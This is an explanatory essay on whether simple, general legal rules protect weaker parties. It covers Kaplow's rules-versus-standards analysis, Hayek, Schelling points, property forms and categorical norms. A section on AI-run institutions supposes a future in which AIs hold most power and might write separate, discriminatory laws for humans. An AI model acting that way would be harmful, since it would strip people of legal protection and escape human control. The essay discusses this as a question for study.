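# Do simple, general rules protect weaker parties, and would they in institutions run by AI?

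## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

Many writers on law and economics hold that simple rules that apply to everyone protect people with little power. Their argument is more about the form of law than its content. Under such rules, someone who wants to harm an unpopular minority has to write an exception aimed at it, persuade others to accept the exception, and risk having the precedent used against them later. The idea has a long history in legal thought, and it now comes up in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI) because software that can draft and apply a code of any length would make writing exceptions almost effortless.

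Speed limits illustrate the reasoning. If a legislature sets one limit for every driver, it has little to debate except the number, and anyone who wants to drive faster has to argue for letting everybody drive faster, including teenagers. If it sets limits by group, truckers can ask for a limit that suits delivery schedules, doctors for one that suits emergencies, and officials for one that suits their own travel. Each request may sound reasonable on its own. But drivers who belong to no organized group have nobody to ask on their behalf, so they keep the lower limit and share the road with everyone who got a higher one.

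Real traffic law lies somewhere between these two pictures. California's *Vehicle Code section 22406*, as published by Public.Law, limits trucks with three or more axles, school buses carrying pupils, and vehicles carrying explosives to 55 miles per hour. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, a physician answering an emergency call is exempt from certain speed limits if the car shows an approved insignia, but must still drive with due regard for others. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 497* (2009) proposed adding a carpool-lane exemption for physicians to that same section.

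Officials have exemptions too. In early 2025 an Arizona police officer cited a state senator, Mark Finchem, for driving 48 miles per hour in a 30 zone. The state constitution shields legislators from most arrests and from civil process during the session and the 15 days before it. Finchem wrote to the police chief asking to have the ticket removed from the record, and a court dismissed it, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Attempts to repeal the immunity had failed in 2012 and 2019. The Arizona House voted 37 to 20 in March 2025 to let voters end it for traffic violations, but the Senate never approved the measure, so it missed the ballot, according to Ballotpedia's *Arizona Exclude Traffic Violations from Legislative Immunity Amendment (2026)*.

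The history of that immunity complicates any simple lesson, however, because it began as an exception for the weaker side. It goes back to the English Bill of Rights and to monarchs who tried to intimidate legislators. A weaker party here means a person or group that cannot defend its interests by force, votes, wealth or skill against those who make or enforce the rules. A member of parliament facing the king's officers could fit that definition, but an Arizona senator facing a traffic officer does not.

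### Timing, complexity and generality

"Simple rules" can mean several things, and the claim changes with the meaning.

A rule is a legal command whose content lawmakers fix before people act, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. A standard is a legal command whose content somebody settles afterwards, when judging the case. A driver told to "drive reasonably" knows little about what that requires until a court decides what was reasonable on that road on that night. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) defined the distinction entirely by this difference in timing. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 1997), a later encyclopedia entry, uses the example of water pollution. A rule can list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard can forbid releasing "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide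 which ones count. The difference is one of degree. If everyone knows that courts will follow a particular government study of the dangers, people can look up the answer in advance, and the standard works almost like a rule.

Complexity is the number of distinctions that a rule or standard draws between cases. A single speed limit for every road would be very simple, and so would an order to cut all pollutants equally, however toxic each one is. A set of rules can be more complex than a standard. Kaplow points out that tax codes consist of rules and draw far more distinctions than a jury would if asked how much tax a person ought to pay. In his analysis, how many distinctions a lawmaker should draw depends on what they cost to write, learn and apply.

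Generality is the range of people and activities that a single rule covers. Mahoney and Sanchirico (2004), in *General and Specific Legal Rules*, distinguish it from the other two properties with a story that the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes told in 1897. One Vermont farmer sued another for breaking his churn. The justice of the peace found nothing about churns in the statutes, so he ruled for the defendant. Any competent judge would have applied the general rule about damage to property. Like the farmer with the broken churn, people whose problems no legislature has anticipated depend entirely on general rules.

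A rule can have one of these properties without the other. Suppose a forty-page formula adjusted the speed limit for rain, daylight, road width and traffic density, and the limit bound every driver, including the governor. That rule would be general but complex. In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Katja Grace imagines politicians changing the law to permit theft from Lebanese people. Such a law would be simple, since it would fit in one line and be easy to apply if people could tell who was Lebanese. But it would not be general, and its simplicity would not protect its victims.

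Grace's example is a carve-out, an exception that removes a named or described group from a rule's protection. A carve-out needs only one extra distinction, so simplicity by itself does little to protect a targeted group. The protection has to come from generality, or from some pressure that makes simple rules tend to be general. Such a pressure probably exists, because every special treatment adds a distinction, and a code with few distinctions has room for few special treatments. A carve-out is also hard to miss in a ten-line code, whereas in a tax code it might go unread for years except by the people who asked for it.

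Writers who praise simple rules do not always keep to these distinctions. Mahoney and Sanchirico cite the legal scholar Richard Epstein's 1995 contrast between simple and complex rules. Epstein counts liability for negligence as a simple rule, along with the rule that the first possessor of a thing owns it. In Kaplow's terms, negligence is mostly a standard, because a court decides after the accident how much care the defendant owed. But the negligence rule is also short and applies to nearly everyone, so Epstein is defending brevity and breadth there, with the rule's content left partly open.

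### Hayek's spring

Much of the modern argument goes back to *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), by the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek asks when one person can coerce another, and gives the case of a man who owns a spring in an oasis. Others settle there expecting to buy water at a reasonable price, but then a second spring dries up, and they must do whatever the owner demands or die. Hayek's remedy is to require the owner to treat all customers alike and charge them the same price. He adds that people learned to curb the state's coercive power by the same principle.

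Equal treatment would help a settler whom the owner dislikes, because the owner could no longer single that settler out, and a price high enough to ruin one customer would drive away or ruin the rest. But an owner who is willing to overcharge everyone can still do so at a uniform price. Equal treatment therefore protects the settler only to the extent that the owner has something to lose from treating all the others just as badly.

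Hayek applies the same idea to property. He argues that people need a private sphere that others may not interfere with, but that if an authority decides item by item what belongs in each person's sphere, the power to coerce passes to that authority. He therefore proposes general rules about how things become someone's property, so that people can work out for themselves what is theirs. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Hayek's The Constitution of Liberty* (2016) summarizes him as saying that the rules must also bind those who make and enforce the laws. In a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2015), he contrasts *leges*, laws that are the same for all, with "privi-leges."

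Others took up the principle but understood it differently. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller put generality first among the requirements of law in 1964. *Equity Outside the Courts* (Blackhawk 2021) opens with the passage, in which Fuller asks only that "there must be rules." This requires less than Hayek's principle, since a kingdom could have clear rules but a different set for each caste. James Buchanan and Roger Congleton (1998) extend Hayek's principle from law to politics. They leave open how much governments should do, but insist that whatever governments do, they do "generally rather than discriminatorily." Mendenhall and Hall call generality perhaps the most widely praised virtue in legislation, and add that commentators praise it "at least in the abstract."

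Hayek's argument depends on rules applying equally to everyone, but it does little to explain why self-interested lawmakers would keep to such rules. One possible reason, from Mahoney and Sanchirico, is that a business lobbying for a lax rule has to reconsider if the same rule will govern everyone else's dangerous activities. Another comes from game theory and relates more directly to simplicity.

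### Meeting in New York

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) asked an informal sample of people in New Haven, Connecticut, to imagine having to meet someone in New York City. Neither person knew where or when to meet, they could not communicate, and both had the same instructions. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all of them chose noon.

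Grand Central is no better a place to meet than a hundred others, but each person picked it because they expected the other to pick it and to expect the same of them. A Schelling point, or focal point, is an option that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to find it obvious. Treating everyone the same may be one when people have to settle on a rule. Lawmakers can favor some group in countless ways but can favor nobody in only one, so those who cannot agree on whom to favor might fall back on equal treatment even if none of them cares about fairness.

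But which answer seems obvious depends on who is asked. Schelling suspected that the answers he collected reflected where his respondents lived. When Steelman (2005), in *Thomas Schelling*, interviewed him decades later, he explained that many of them had been Yale students in the 1950s, when most New England colleges admitted only men or only women. Couples met in New York, and their trains all ran to Grand Central. Students he had asked since then almost never named the station. If fifty years and a change in college admissions can change a Schelling point, an AI might find a different one, or none. A distinction between humans and machines could seem as obvious to an AI as equal treatment does.

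### When AI runs the institution

An AI-run institution is a court, agency, market or legal order in which AI systems make, apply or enforce the rules. These arrangements have little in common, and the weaker party differs in each.

In the most familiar arrangement, AI applies human law. An elected legislature still writes the traffic statute, but a traffic authority's software might read the camera footage, check each car against the statute and issue the fine. The weaker party is much the same as today, for instance a driver who cannot afford a lawyer. But the legislature no longer has to keep its traffic code short enough for a police officer to remember.

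In a market where AI agents act for people, by contrast, a tenant's agent bargains with a landlord's agent over a lease that neither human will read. The person with the worse agent is probably the one at risk. The lease can be as intricate as the agents can handle, and adding a clause that disadvantages one kind of tenant takes almost no effort.

In the remaining case, AIs hold most of the power in society. They own most of the property, do most of the work, and enforce the law mainly against one another. Humans are the weaker party, including those who are rich and well connected now.

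The economist Robin Hanson wrote about that last case in "Prefer Law To Values," a 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He had asked a class of law and economics students what sort of robots they would want in the future, and most wanted weak ones that would stay lower in status. At a workshop that same week, about two dozen experts were more willing to accept powerful robots but mostly agreed that the robots must have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had the wrong priorities. Someone who has to emigrate, he wrote, wants a country with useful trading partners where the law keeps theft and violence in check, rather than one chosen because its people are short and stupid or because of their answers to a survey of values.

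Hanson applies this to two periods. While robots are not vastly more capable than people, people should want them capable and law-abiding, because such robots make good partners. Once robots are vastly more capable, humans will have few skills to sell and will be like retirees choosing a country to live in, who need low prices and secure savings. Hanson argues that if AIs keep the peace with humans through the same law they use among themselves, humans could live comfortably on their "retirement income" in a very rich world, though not at its center.

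The argument depends on humans and AIs living under the same law. A retiree is safe in a foreign country partly because the locals rely on the same courts and property law to protect their own savings, and would hesitate to damage those institutions. The post gives no reason why AIs would keep one law for both groups when they could just as easily write separate laws for themselves and for humans. Later writers disagree about whether AIs would keep a shared law. They include Grace, Salib and Goldstein (2026), who propose giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts, and Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*.

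The claim about simple rules raises two questions. The first is whether simplicity or generality in fact protects weaker parties in human institutions, or whether the strong get their way under any form of law. The second is whether the protection, if it exists, depends on the limits of human minds. Legislators might keep a single speed limit because nobody could remember a thousand of them, a reason that wouldn't apply to a machine that could. They might also keep it because each group fears the exceptions other groups would ask for. Better memory wouldn't remove that fear, and AIs that had to live with one another might share it. Hanson's retirees would need simple rules to be kept for a reason like this, which doesn't depend on human limits.

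## Why are most rules simpler than the situations they govern?

Two cars going 55 miles per hour on the same road can pose very different dangers if one has new brakes and an alert driver, and the other has worn tires and a driver who has been awake for twenty hours. The same speed limit applies to both. A legislature could write a limit that took brakes, tires and sleep into account, but someone would have to work out how much each one matters, drivers would have to learn the result, and the police would have to establish the facts about every car they stopped. The effort of writing a rule, learning it or applying it to a case is called an information cost.

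In Kaplow's account, the choice between rules and standards depends on who pays these costs and how often. A rule costs more to write than a standard because the lawmaker has to do the research before anyone acts. A standard postpones the research, so the court and everyone who wants to know what the law requires have to do some of it later. One of Kaplow's examples is the disposal of dry-cleaning fluids. A small shop would struggle to find out what a disposal method does to the environment, and if thousands of shops tried, each would be paying for the same study. An agency can instead do the study once and publish a list of permitted methods. For a substance that hardly anyone uses, the study might cost more than it saves, and a standard such as a general ban on hazardous disposal is enough.

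Suppose the study costs $900,000 and the published list saves each shop $300 in advice. The rule pays for itself once 3,000 shops rely on it. Whether a rule is worth writing therefore depends on how often people do the thing it governs, which may have little to do with how often they go to court over it. Kaplow points out that a clear rule can produce very few cases because countless people comply with it cheaply. He also notes that negligence suits are common, even though some arise from accidents too odd for any lawmaker to have written a rule for them.

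How often a situation arises also affects how much detail a rule should have. A rule for something people do every day is worth getting right, which may mean drawing more distinctions. A court hearing a one-off dispute over a modest sum won't spend much time on fine points, and the parties won't hire many experts to raise them. That is one reason standards often turn out cruder in practice than rules such as those in a tax code. This matters especially to poor litigants, because the careful attention that a standard seems to promise depends on somebody paying to put the facts before the judge.

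### Who bothers to learn a detailed rule?

In *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules* (Kaplow, 1995), people decide whether to learn the law by comparing the cost of learning it with what they stand to gain. An example with invented numbers shows how the choice works.

In a hypothetical case, owners of storage tanks sometimes want to drain them into a river. Draining a tank does harm of 20 if the contents are mild and 80 if they are toxic, and the two are equally likely. The benefit to owners is spread evenly from 0 to 100. A simple rule charges every owner who drains a tank 50, the average harm. A more complex rule charges 20 for a mild release and 80 for a toxic one, but owners don't know which charge they face unless they study the rule and have the tank tested.

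Under the simple rule, owners drain the tank if their benefit is above 50. Under the complex rule, owners who haven't learned their type expect to pay 50 on average, so they behave the same way. Learning the type is worthless to an owner with a benefit of 10, who would hold back even at a charge of 20, and to an owner with a benefit of 95, who would go ahead even at 80. It is worth most to an owner with a benefit of 50, who can expect to gain nothing by draining the tank without the test. After testing, that owner drains the tank if the charge is 20, for a profit of 30, and holds back if it is 80. The two charges are equally likely, so the test is worth 15 on average.

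The value of learning falls evenly on either side of a benefit of 50, reaching zero at 20 and 80. If learning costs nothing, the average gain over the flat charge is 4.5 per owner. If it costs c, where c is at most 15, only owners with benefits between 20 + 2c and 80 − 2c will pay for it, and the average net gain per owner is (15 − c)²/50.

| Charge | Cost of learning | Who learns (by benefit) | Toxic releases per 100 owners | Mild releases per 100 owners | Average net gain per owner |
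|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 for all | none needed | nobody | 25 | 25 | baseline |
| 20 or 80 | 0 | everyone | 10 | 40 | 4.5 |
| 20 or 80 | 5 | 30 to 70 | 15 | 35 | 2 |
| 20 or 80 | 15 | nobody | 25 | 25 | 0 |

The people most exposed here may be those who live downstream. If the charges go to the treasury and not to them, they care about the harm. When learning the rules is free, the detailed rule cuts that harm from 25 per owner to 16, mostly by stopping toxic releases that a flat charge of 50 made too cheap. So a complex rule can protect a weaker party better than a simple one, provided the people it is meant to restrain learn what it requires.

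Among the owners, the gains go to those who can learn cheaply. Suppose half are large firms with their own lawyers and chemists, for whom learning costs nothing, and half are small operators, for whom it costs 15. The large firms gain 4.5 each on average and the small operators gain nothing. Writing and enforcing the more detailed rule also costs, say, 1 per owner, which everyone pays through taxes. The large firms then gain 3.5 each on average, while the small operators lose 1 each. The average across all owners is still a gain of 1.25, so an official who looked only at the average would approve the rule.

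Small operators who go ahead without learning which charge applies also take on more risk, because they now face either 20 or 80 instead of a certain 50. Kaplow notes that this can make people who dislike risk worse off. A bill for 80 might close a small business but hardly affect a large one. Free legal advice would solve only part of the problem, because operators must also find out about their own activity, such as the chemical content of a discharge.

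Kaplow is nonetheless wary of two common complaints about complex law, that it costs too much to comply with and that hardly anyone knows what is in it. In the tank example, when learning the rule costs 5, 40 in every 100 owners pay to learn it, spending 200 in total, and the rule does a lot of good. When learning costs 14, only 4 in 100 pay, spending 56 in total, and the rule is nearly useless. So low spending on compliance can mean that people have given up on learning the rule. Kaplow answers the second complaint by imagining a complex scheme that regulates the routes for transporting hazardous substances. Most drivers never carry such substances and can safely ignore the scheme, while companies that haul them every week will study it closely.

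That example is favorable because the people who ignore the rule are the people it hardly concerns. A tenant facing eviction may have much to gain from a detailed housing code but lack the means to learn it. Kaplow's reassurance doesn't extend to such cases.

### Rights that strangers have to recognize

A landlord and a tenant at least chose to deal with each other. But people who had no part in making a legal arrangement sometimes have to learn about it too, and property law seems to treat such arrangements with special care.

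People can write almost any contract they like, but they can create only a few kinds of property right. They can own a thing outright, lease it, or hold an easement, which is a right to use someone else's land for a limited purpose such as crossing it. There are some others, but courts generally won't enforce a new kind that two people have invented. Lawyers in civil-law countries call this the *numerus clausus*, or "closed number". According to Merrill and Smith, in *Optimal Standardization in the Law of Property*, the common law follows the same principle without naming it, and the principle appears in every modern property system.

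Merrill and Smith's explanation for why property law allows only a fixed list of forms is that a contract binds the people who made it, whereas a property right binds everybody. If a woman sells her neighbor the right to ride her bicycle on rainy days, and the law treats this as property, whoever buys the bicycle from her must hand it over when it rains. Once a few bicycles like this are in circulation, people buying ordinary bicycles have to ask about rain too, and about any other right a previous owner might have sold. The two neighbors do almost none of this checking, so they have no reason to take it into account. A fixed list of forms spares buyers these questions, but people who had a good use for an unusual right lose out, a loss Merrill and Smith call frustration costs. The neighbors can still sign a contract, although it won't bind the next owner. On this account, the best number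 of forms is more than one, but small enough for strangers to keep track of.

The stranger in this argument is sometimes a weaker party. When the law allows only a few forms of property right, someone who buys a house without expert advice has fewer kinds of hidden claim to worry about. But limiting the forms has no effect on who holds the rights, so three families could still own all the land in a country.

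Later work has loosened the theory somewhat. The list of permitted property forms is often stricter in the civil codes than in practice, and Chang and Smith (2015) report in *The Numerus Clausus Principle, Property Customs, and the Emergence of New Property* that courts in several jurisdictions have let customs create new forms. This is less of a problem for the theory than it sounds, because people who already live by a custom have little left to learn about it. In *Property as Modularity*, Merrill, who developed the original theory with Smith, accepts with reservations that Smith's later idea of modularity improves on it. A modular system consists of units that outsiders can deal with without knowing what is inside them. For example, a passer-by needs to know that a parked car belongs to somebody else, but not who lent the money for it.

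The legal scholar Meredith Render offers a rival explanation, that standard forms help people grasp risk. Render blames much of the 2007 housing collapse on a failure to understand how destructive complexity can be in interests that are very easy to sell. If that is right, making it cheaper to learn about an interest gives buyers only limited protection. Large banks also bought mortgage securities, and they could afford all the advice they wanted.

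### What people find hard to follow

Even someone who knows a rule well has to carry it out. In 2019 the economist Ryan Oprea, in *What Makes a Rule Complex?*, measured how much people dislike doing this. His 275 subjects, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Barbara, each followed 14 rules for typing letters in response to other letters on a screen. One of the easiest rules was to type one letter until a certain other letter appeared, then type a different letter from then on. Afterwards the subjects stated how much they would have to be paid to follow each rule again instead of earning $2 for typing a single letter over and over.

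On average, participants wanted an extra $0.69 to follow the easiest of the 14 rules and $1.79 to follow the hardest. The median participant made only one mistake in 14 attempts, but more than nine in ten would still give up money to avoid the average rule. The payment they wanted depended mainly on the number of what computer scientists call states, the different sets of instructions a person might have to follow at a given moment. Each additional state raised the payment by about 20 percent, and each additional event to watch for raised it by about half as much.

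Wording also mattered. Two of the rules required the same typing, but Oprea described one in four steps when two would have been enough. Subjects wanted $1.79 for the longer version and $1.00 for the shorter one. They apparently didn't notice that they could simplify the longer one. If people treat statutes the same way, bad drafting can burden them as heavily as a law that requires more of them.

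Some of Oprea's rules correspond to strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better in any single round by cheating, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. A player using the "grim" strategy cooperates until the other player cheats once, and then cheats forever. A more lenient player puts up with cheating until the third time and starts afresh if the other player cooperates again. The lenient rule requires keeping track of more, and subjects would pay about twice as much to avoid it as to avoid the grim one. Similarly, it is easier for a benefits office to permanently bar anyone who misses an appointment than to allow three missed appointments and a way back, though claimants would much prefer the more lenient rule.

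The costs also varied widely from person to person. Subjects who scored lower on tests of reasoning and memory worked more slowly, made more mistakes and found the rules more costly. Practice helped a great deal, but much of the benefit disappeared when Oprea changed a rule's letters and kept its structure. A lawyer who handles the same kind of claim every week gets practice that someone who makes one such claim in a lifetime doesn't. Typing letters is very different from filing taxes. The experiment also leaves out the work of discovering that a rule exists, so it probably understates the gap between specialists and everybody else.

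In a later experiment, reported in *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, subjects chose repeatedly between options with uncertain payoffs. Most used procedures that were simpler than the best available one and often earned less. When a computer kept track of past events for them, they switched to the most complex and profitable procedures. At least in this setting, subjects had preferred simple procedures because remembering past events took effort. Microdirectives, commands that a machine generates for one person in one situation, would similarly reduce how much people have to remember to follow the law.

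### How simple should the law be?

None of this makes simplicity good in itself. Kaplow observes that the simplest rule might permit every act, which would leave people who can't defend themselves with no protection. A tax that took the same sum from every adult would be simple and general, but it would take a far larger share of a cleaner's income than of a banker's. *Accuracy, Complexity, and the Income Tax* (Kaplow 1994) answers the complaint that income tax is too complicated by arguing that measuring people's ability to pay accurately requires some complexity. Kaplow advises adding detail until the burden of one more distinction would equal its benefit.

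A rule may also be complex because the weaker side in a dispute won a concession. Driesen (2014), in *Complexity and Simplicity in Law*, argues that complexity often arises from compromises between competing interests, and calls it a hallmark of moderation. A hardship exemption makes a tax law longer, but somebody may have bargained for it on behalf of people who couldn't pay.

Epstein (2006) takes the other side, arguing in *The Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules* that law has to cope with ordinary people's limited understanding and self-interest without giving too much power to officials, whose own motives and abilities are "not above suspicion." For private disputes, Epstein recommends three kinds of traditional rule, all of which leave officials little to decide. Rules of absolute priority, such as first possession, settle whose claim comes first. Rules of the second kind judge conduct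 by its outcome and ignore effort, so a court asks whether the defendant's blasting broke the window, not how carefully the crew worked. The third kind divides gains or losses by a simple proportion, as when each creditor of a bankrupt shop receives the same fraction of what it owed them.

The tank example shows why the disagreement between Epstein and Kaplow matters. It assumed that officials charge 20 for the releases that do harm of 20. Suppose instead that they stamp each tank "mild" or "toxic" in advance, so that owners learn their charge for free, but the stamp has nothing to do with the contents. The detailed rule then loses 4.5 per owner compared with the flat charge, as much as an accurate one gains. With these numbers, officials have to stamp at least three tanks in four correctly before the detailed rule does any good. An honest agency with a competent laboratory could do that,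 but one that stamped tanks "mild" as a favor might not, and the people downstream would be slow to find out.

Kaplow mentions that regulators may care more about their own costs than about the costs of those who have to comply, but in his basic model the person drawing the distinctions is trying to get them right. *Response To*, a forum post on who likes simple rules, gives a reason to doubt this: "Discretion and complexity favor those with power." If an official can weigh dozens of factors, people who depend on the decision have a reason to please anyone who might influence it, even in unrelated matters. An official who adopts a simple rule gives up that power over them, which may be why officials don't do so more often.

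The two sides also disagree about evasion. *Simple rules for a complex regulatory world*, which extends Epstein's approach to finance, warns that complex regulation leads to errors by regulators and to regulatory arbitrage, where firms rearrange their business to fall under the mildest rule. Kaplow makes nearly the opposite point about tax, arguing that taxpayers devise elaborate schemes to get around simple commands and that a more complex law that defeats the schemes might save everyone money. Both can happen, because a broad rule that treats two very similar transactions differently invites people to relabel one as the other, and a further distinction may close that gap or create others.

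There is some reason to think that many of the distinctions in tax law were never meant to close gaps. Delmotte (2020), in *Simple Rules and the Political Economy of Income Taxation*, attributes part of the complexity of the American income tax to special treatment for particular investments and business expenses, and quotes the economist Richard Wagner's description of a code "so large that no one can read it." Delmotte would replace the targeted deductions with a uniform rule for expenses. Information costs alone would never have produced such a code, since they give lawmakers a reason to leave distinctions out. The distinctions exist because some people wanted them enough to lobby for them and had the resources to learn how they worked.

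## Why do separate agents settle on simple dividing lines?

The limits that armies respect in war are often crude, even though armies employ lawyers, mapmakers and staff to study the enemy, and so should find a complicated rule easier to learn than a dry cleaner would. Germany and the Western Allies never used poison gas against each other's troops in the Second World War, and the United States used no nuclear weapons in Korea. The European belligerents had all signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed chemical weapons, but only the threat of gas in return enforced it. In a passage on limited war reproduced in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, Schelling points out that "some gas" raises complicated questions of how much and where, which "no gas" avoids.

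A commander who fired six gas shells at an isolated hilltop might consider this a modest use, but the enemy might see it as a first step and fire sixty at a railway junction. The two sides could hardly negotiate a limit on the number of shells, since each would distrust the other's figures and even an offer to talk can look like weakness. They would have to reach an understanding with little or no communication, which Schelling calls tacit bargaining.

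A river can serve as a dividing line in the same way as "no gas". If a retreating army stops at a river, the enemy can believe that the army intends to stand there, because there is no obvious next place to stop. If the army stops in the middle of a plain, the enemy has reason to think that one more push would move it another mile. The army may therefore do best to stop at the river even if it is a poor place to fight.

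In another of Schelling's puzzles, two people have parachuted into unfamiliar country with identical maps and must find each other. On a map with several houses and a single bridge, seven of eight respondents chose the bridge. On other maps, people chose a single crossroads among many houses, or a single house among many crossroads. Being the only one of its kind seems to have mattered more than what the landmark was. Schelling also asked people to divide $100 into two piles, which they won if a partner divided it the same way, and 36 of 41 split it evenly.

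The need for a common answer is different from the need to save effort in learning rules. An owner of a storage tank who could learn a detailed rule without effort would gain from it whatever the other owners did. A parachutist with a perfect memory and a better map gains nothing unless the partner picks the same spot, and the extra detail may only add more spots to choose from. However intelligent the parties are, they still need a common answer, but more intelligent parties may settle on one that nobody else would find simple. Schelling remarks that people lost in a circular area might go to its center, but that only someone versed in mathematics would expect to meet a partner at the center of gravity of an irregular area.

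### Why a limit of 50 slides

A numerical limit may fail as a rule even though "no more than 50" is almost as easy to remember as "none". Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues (2018) give a reason in *Why norms are categorical*. They ask when people who must punish together can base punishment on the amount of harm, such as the number of civilians a ruler has killed, and when they can base it only on a category, such as the use of chemical weapons.

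Suppose two governments want to punish a ruler if his harm to civilians exceeds 50 on some scale. Each measures the harm separately, with an error of up to 5 points. If the true figure is 52, one might read 48 and the other 56, and they can't compare readings before they act. In an example from the paper, each government gets 4 if both punish or neither does, 0 if it punishes alone, and 2 if only the other punishes. A government is then willing to punish only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do so.

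Suppose each government expects the other to punish at any reading above 50. A government that reads 51 knows that the true figure is between 46 and 56, so the other's reading could be anything from 41 to 61. In *The Emergence of Categorical Norms*, Yoeli, Dalkiran and colleagues derive the chance that the other's reading is above 50. With these numbers, that chance is 1 − (60 − s)²/200 for a government whose own reading s is between 50 and 60, and (s − 40)²/200 for one whose reading is between 40 and 50.

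| Own reading | Chance that the other reads above 50 | Expected payoff from punishing | Expected payoff from holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 12.5% | 0.50 | 3.75 |
| 50 | 50% | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 51 | 59.5% | 2.38 | 2.81 |
| 52 | 68% | 2.72 | 2.64 |
| 55 | 87.5% | 3.50 | 2.25 |
| 60 | 100% | 4.00 | 2.00 |

Under the norm, the government should punish at a reading of 51, but it does better by holding back, so it punishes only at about 51.8 or above. The other government can work this out. It must now consider whether its partner's reading exceeds 51.8, so it holds back until its own reading reaches about 53.7. Each round of this reasoning raises the limit by another 1.8 points. After ten rounds the limit is above 68, and it keeps rising until neither government punishes anyone.

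The slide can also go the other way. Suppose standing aside while the other government punishes is the worse mistake, and a government will punish if there is a one-third chance that the other will too. Then each government will also punish at readings just below 50, and the limit falls until they punish rulers whatever the harm. Better instruments only slow the slide. With an error of half a point, each step is a tenth as long, but the steps continue.

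The participants don't have to reason through all these rounds. Hoffman and colleagues simulated populations in which successful strategies spread and a few members experimented with other limits. The average limit drifted step by step until either everyone always punished or no one ever did.

A ban on chemical weapons works differently. Suppose rulers use such weapons in one case out of five, and each government's inspectors test for chemical residue and are wrong 5 percent of the time. A government that finds residue can be 79 percent confident that the other found it too, which is more than the two-thirds it needs to act. A government that finds none puts the chance that the other did at about 6 percent, so it holds back. Neither result leaves a government indifferent between acting and holding back, so neither government has a reason to depart from the norm.

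But a categorical ban can also fail. If rulers used chemical weapons in only one case out of fifty and the inspectors were no more accurate, most positive tests would be false alarms. By the same formula, a government with a positive test would then see only a 30 percent chance that the other had one too, and the ban would collapse along with the numerical limit. A clear prohibition may therefore do little for people who suffer a rare abuse that outsiders find hard to verify.

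The model allows the norm to have a few broad grades of harm, such as minor and serious assault, but not a fine scale that each enforcer reads separately. With ten grades and readings that are off by at most one grade, a limit can hold as long as the confidence each government needs is between one-third and two-thirds. With twenty grades and errors of up to two, that range shrinks to between 40 and 60 percent.

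### What would let a limit hold

Hoffman and colleagues' argument applies where several parties must act together and none has authority over the rest, as when nations punish a ruler or citizens resist a government. They accept that numerical limits work when one enforcer can act alone, and give the example of the Environmental Protection Agency suing companies whose pollution exceeds a set level. Speed limits are easier to enforce for the same reason, since a police officer who clocks a car at 61 can write the ticket without wondering what another officer saw.

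Even then, the limit can hold if everybody sees the same figure. Students could follow a custom of wearing flip-flops only when the public thermometer over Harvard Square showed at least 95 degrees, because each would know what the others had read. The custom could survive even if the thermometer were wrong by ten degrees. France and the United States could similarly enforce a limit on civilian deaths if they committed to reviewing all their estimates together at the United Nations. A binding promise to punish above a certain reading would also work.

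Talk alone might not remove the pressure toward simple lines, because a government that sells arms to the offender has a reason to report a low count, and its partner has a reason to doubt the report. Information that the parties can't distort or hide does remove it. Enforcers who all read the same tamper-proof record could hold to a limit of 50, or of 50.37. Machines might keep and share such records much more easily than governments do, and if so, they would lose this particular reason for preferring simple lines.

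Hoffman and colleagues concede that categories are popular partly because they are easier to notice, describe and remember. They doubt that this is the whole explanation, because categorical norms survive where the stakes are high and people deliberate at length. Franklin Roosevelt's military advisers argued that gas would be more effective or more humane than conventional weapons on Iwo Jima, but the United States didn't use it. Barack Obama considered war after Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, used chemical weapons, but had done little while Assad killed roughly 100,000 civilians by other means. These few famous cases fit the model, but they don't rule out other motives, such as revulsion at gas or fear of retaliation.

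Yoeli and colleagues looked for the same pattern in ordinary judgments. They asked 501 people online about invented misdeeds, including a government's execution of between one and ten peaceful protest leaders. Respondents judged the government much more harshly if it had executed one leader than if the reports of executions were unfounded. Beyond the first execution, the number of deaths made almost no difference to how wrong they thought it was, or to whether they wanted allied countries to denounce it.

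The contrast is striking, but each respondent saw only one version of the story. People who never compare one death with ten may have no way to judge how much the number matters, and a single political murder already seems about as wrong as most acts can.

A second experiment, with 578 people and small sums of real money, is harder to explain that way. One player could roll a fair die or one more likely to cost somebody else money. Some participants could pay to punish that player, while others stood to lose the money and could pay to leave the game. Doubling the possible loss from 25 to 50 cents changed the amount people would pay to leave more than the amount they would pay to punish. The choice of die affected both amounts. The punishers had nobody to coordinate with, so the result is at most evidence of a habit that people carry over from situations where others' support matters. The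 statistical comparison was also too weak to show that punishers neglected the size of the loss more than they neglected unfairness.

### Lines that include and lines that exclude

If the theory is right, it explains why rights can be firm even when their boundaries are imprecise. A chimpanzee may be cleverer than a small child, and may feel more than an adult in a coma, but people who had to defend a right together could agree on who is human and could never agree on how much intelligence or feeling to require. The least capable humans benefit because nobody has to measure their abilities before protecting them. Hoffman and colleagues say torture works similarly. People can jointly enforce a ban, but a rule allowing torture whenever it prevented more suffering than it caused would depend on two quantities that no two observers would estimate alike.

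The same reasoning applies to institutions that oppressed weaker people. Under Jim Crow, the laws and customs of racial segregation in the American South, black passengers had to give up their seats to white ones, but no rule made everyone with darker skin stand for anyone with lighter skin. The "one drop" rule, which counted a person with any black ancestry as black, turned a continuous difference into a category that a whole society could enforce. Hoffman and colleagues add that short, heavy or unattractive people have never faced institutionalized discrimination of this kind, nor have they had equally strong norms to protect them. Many people treat them worse, but each acts independently.

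The need to coordinate therefore favors clear boundaries, whether or not they are just. A rule that denies a right to a group everyone can identify, such as humans in a society run by AIs, is as clear as a rule that grants the right to everyone. But the need to coordinate does discourage vague or graduated exceptions, such as a right that weakens as its holder becomes less useful. That could matter a good deal to people who would otherwise lose their rights gradually.

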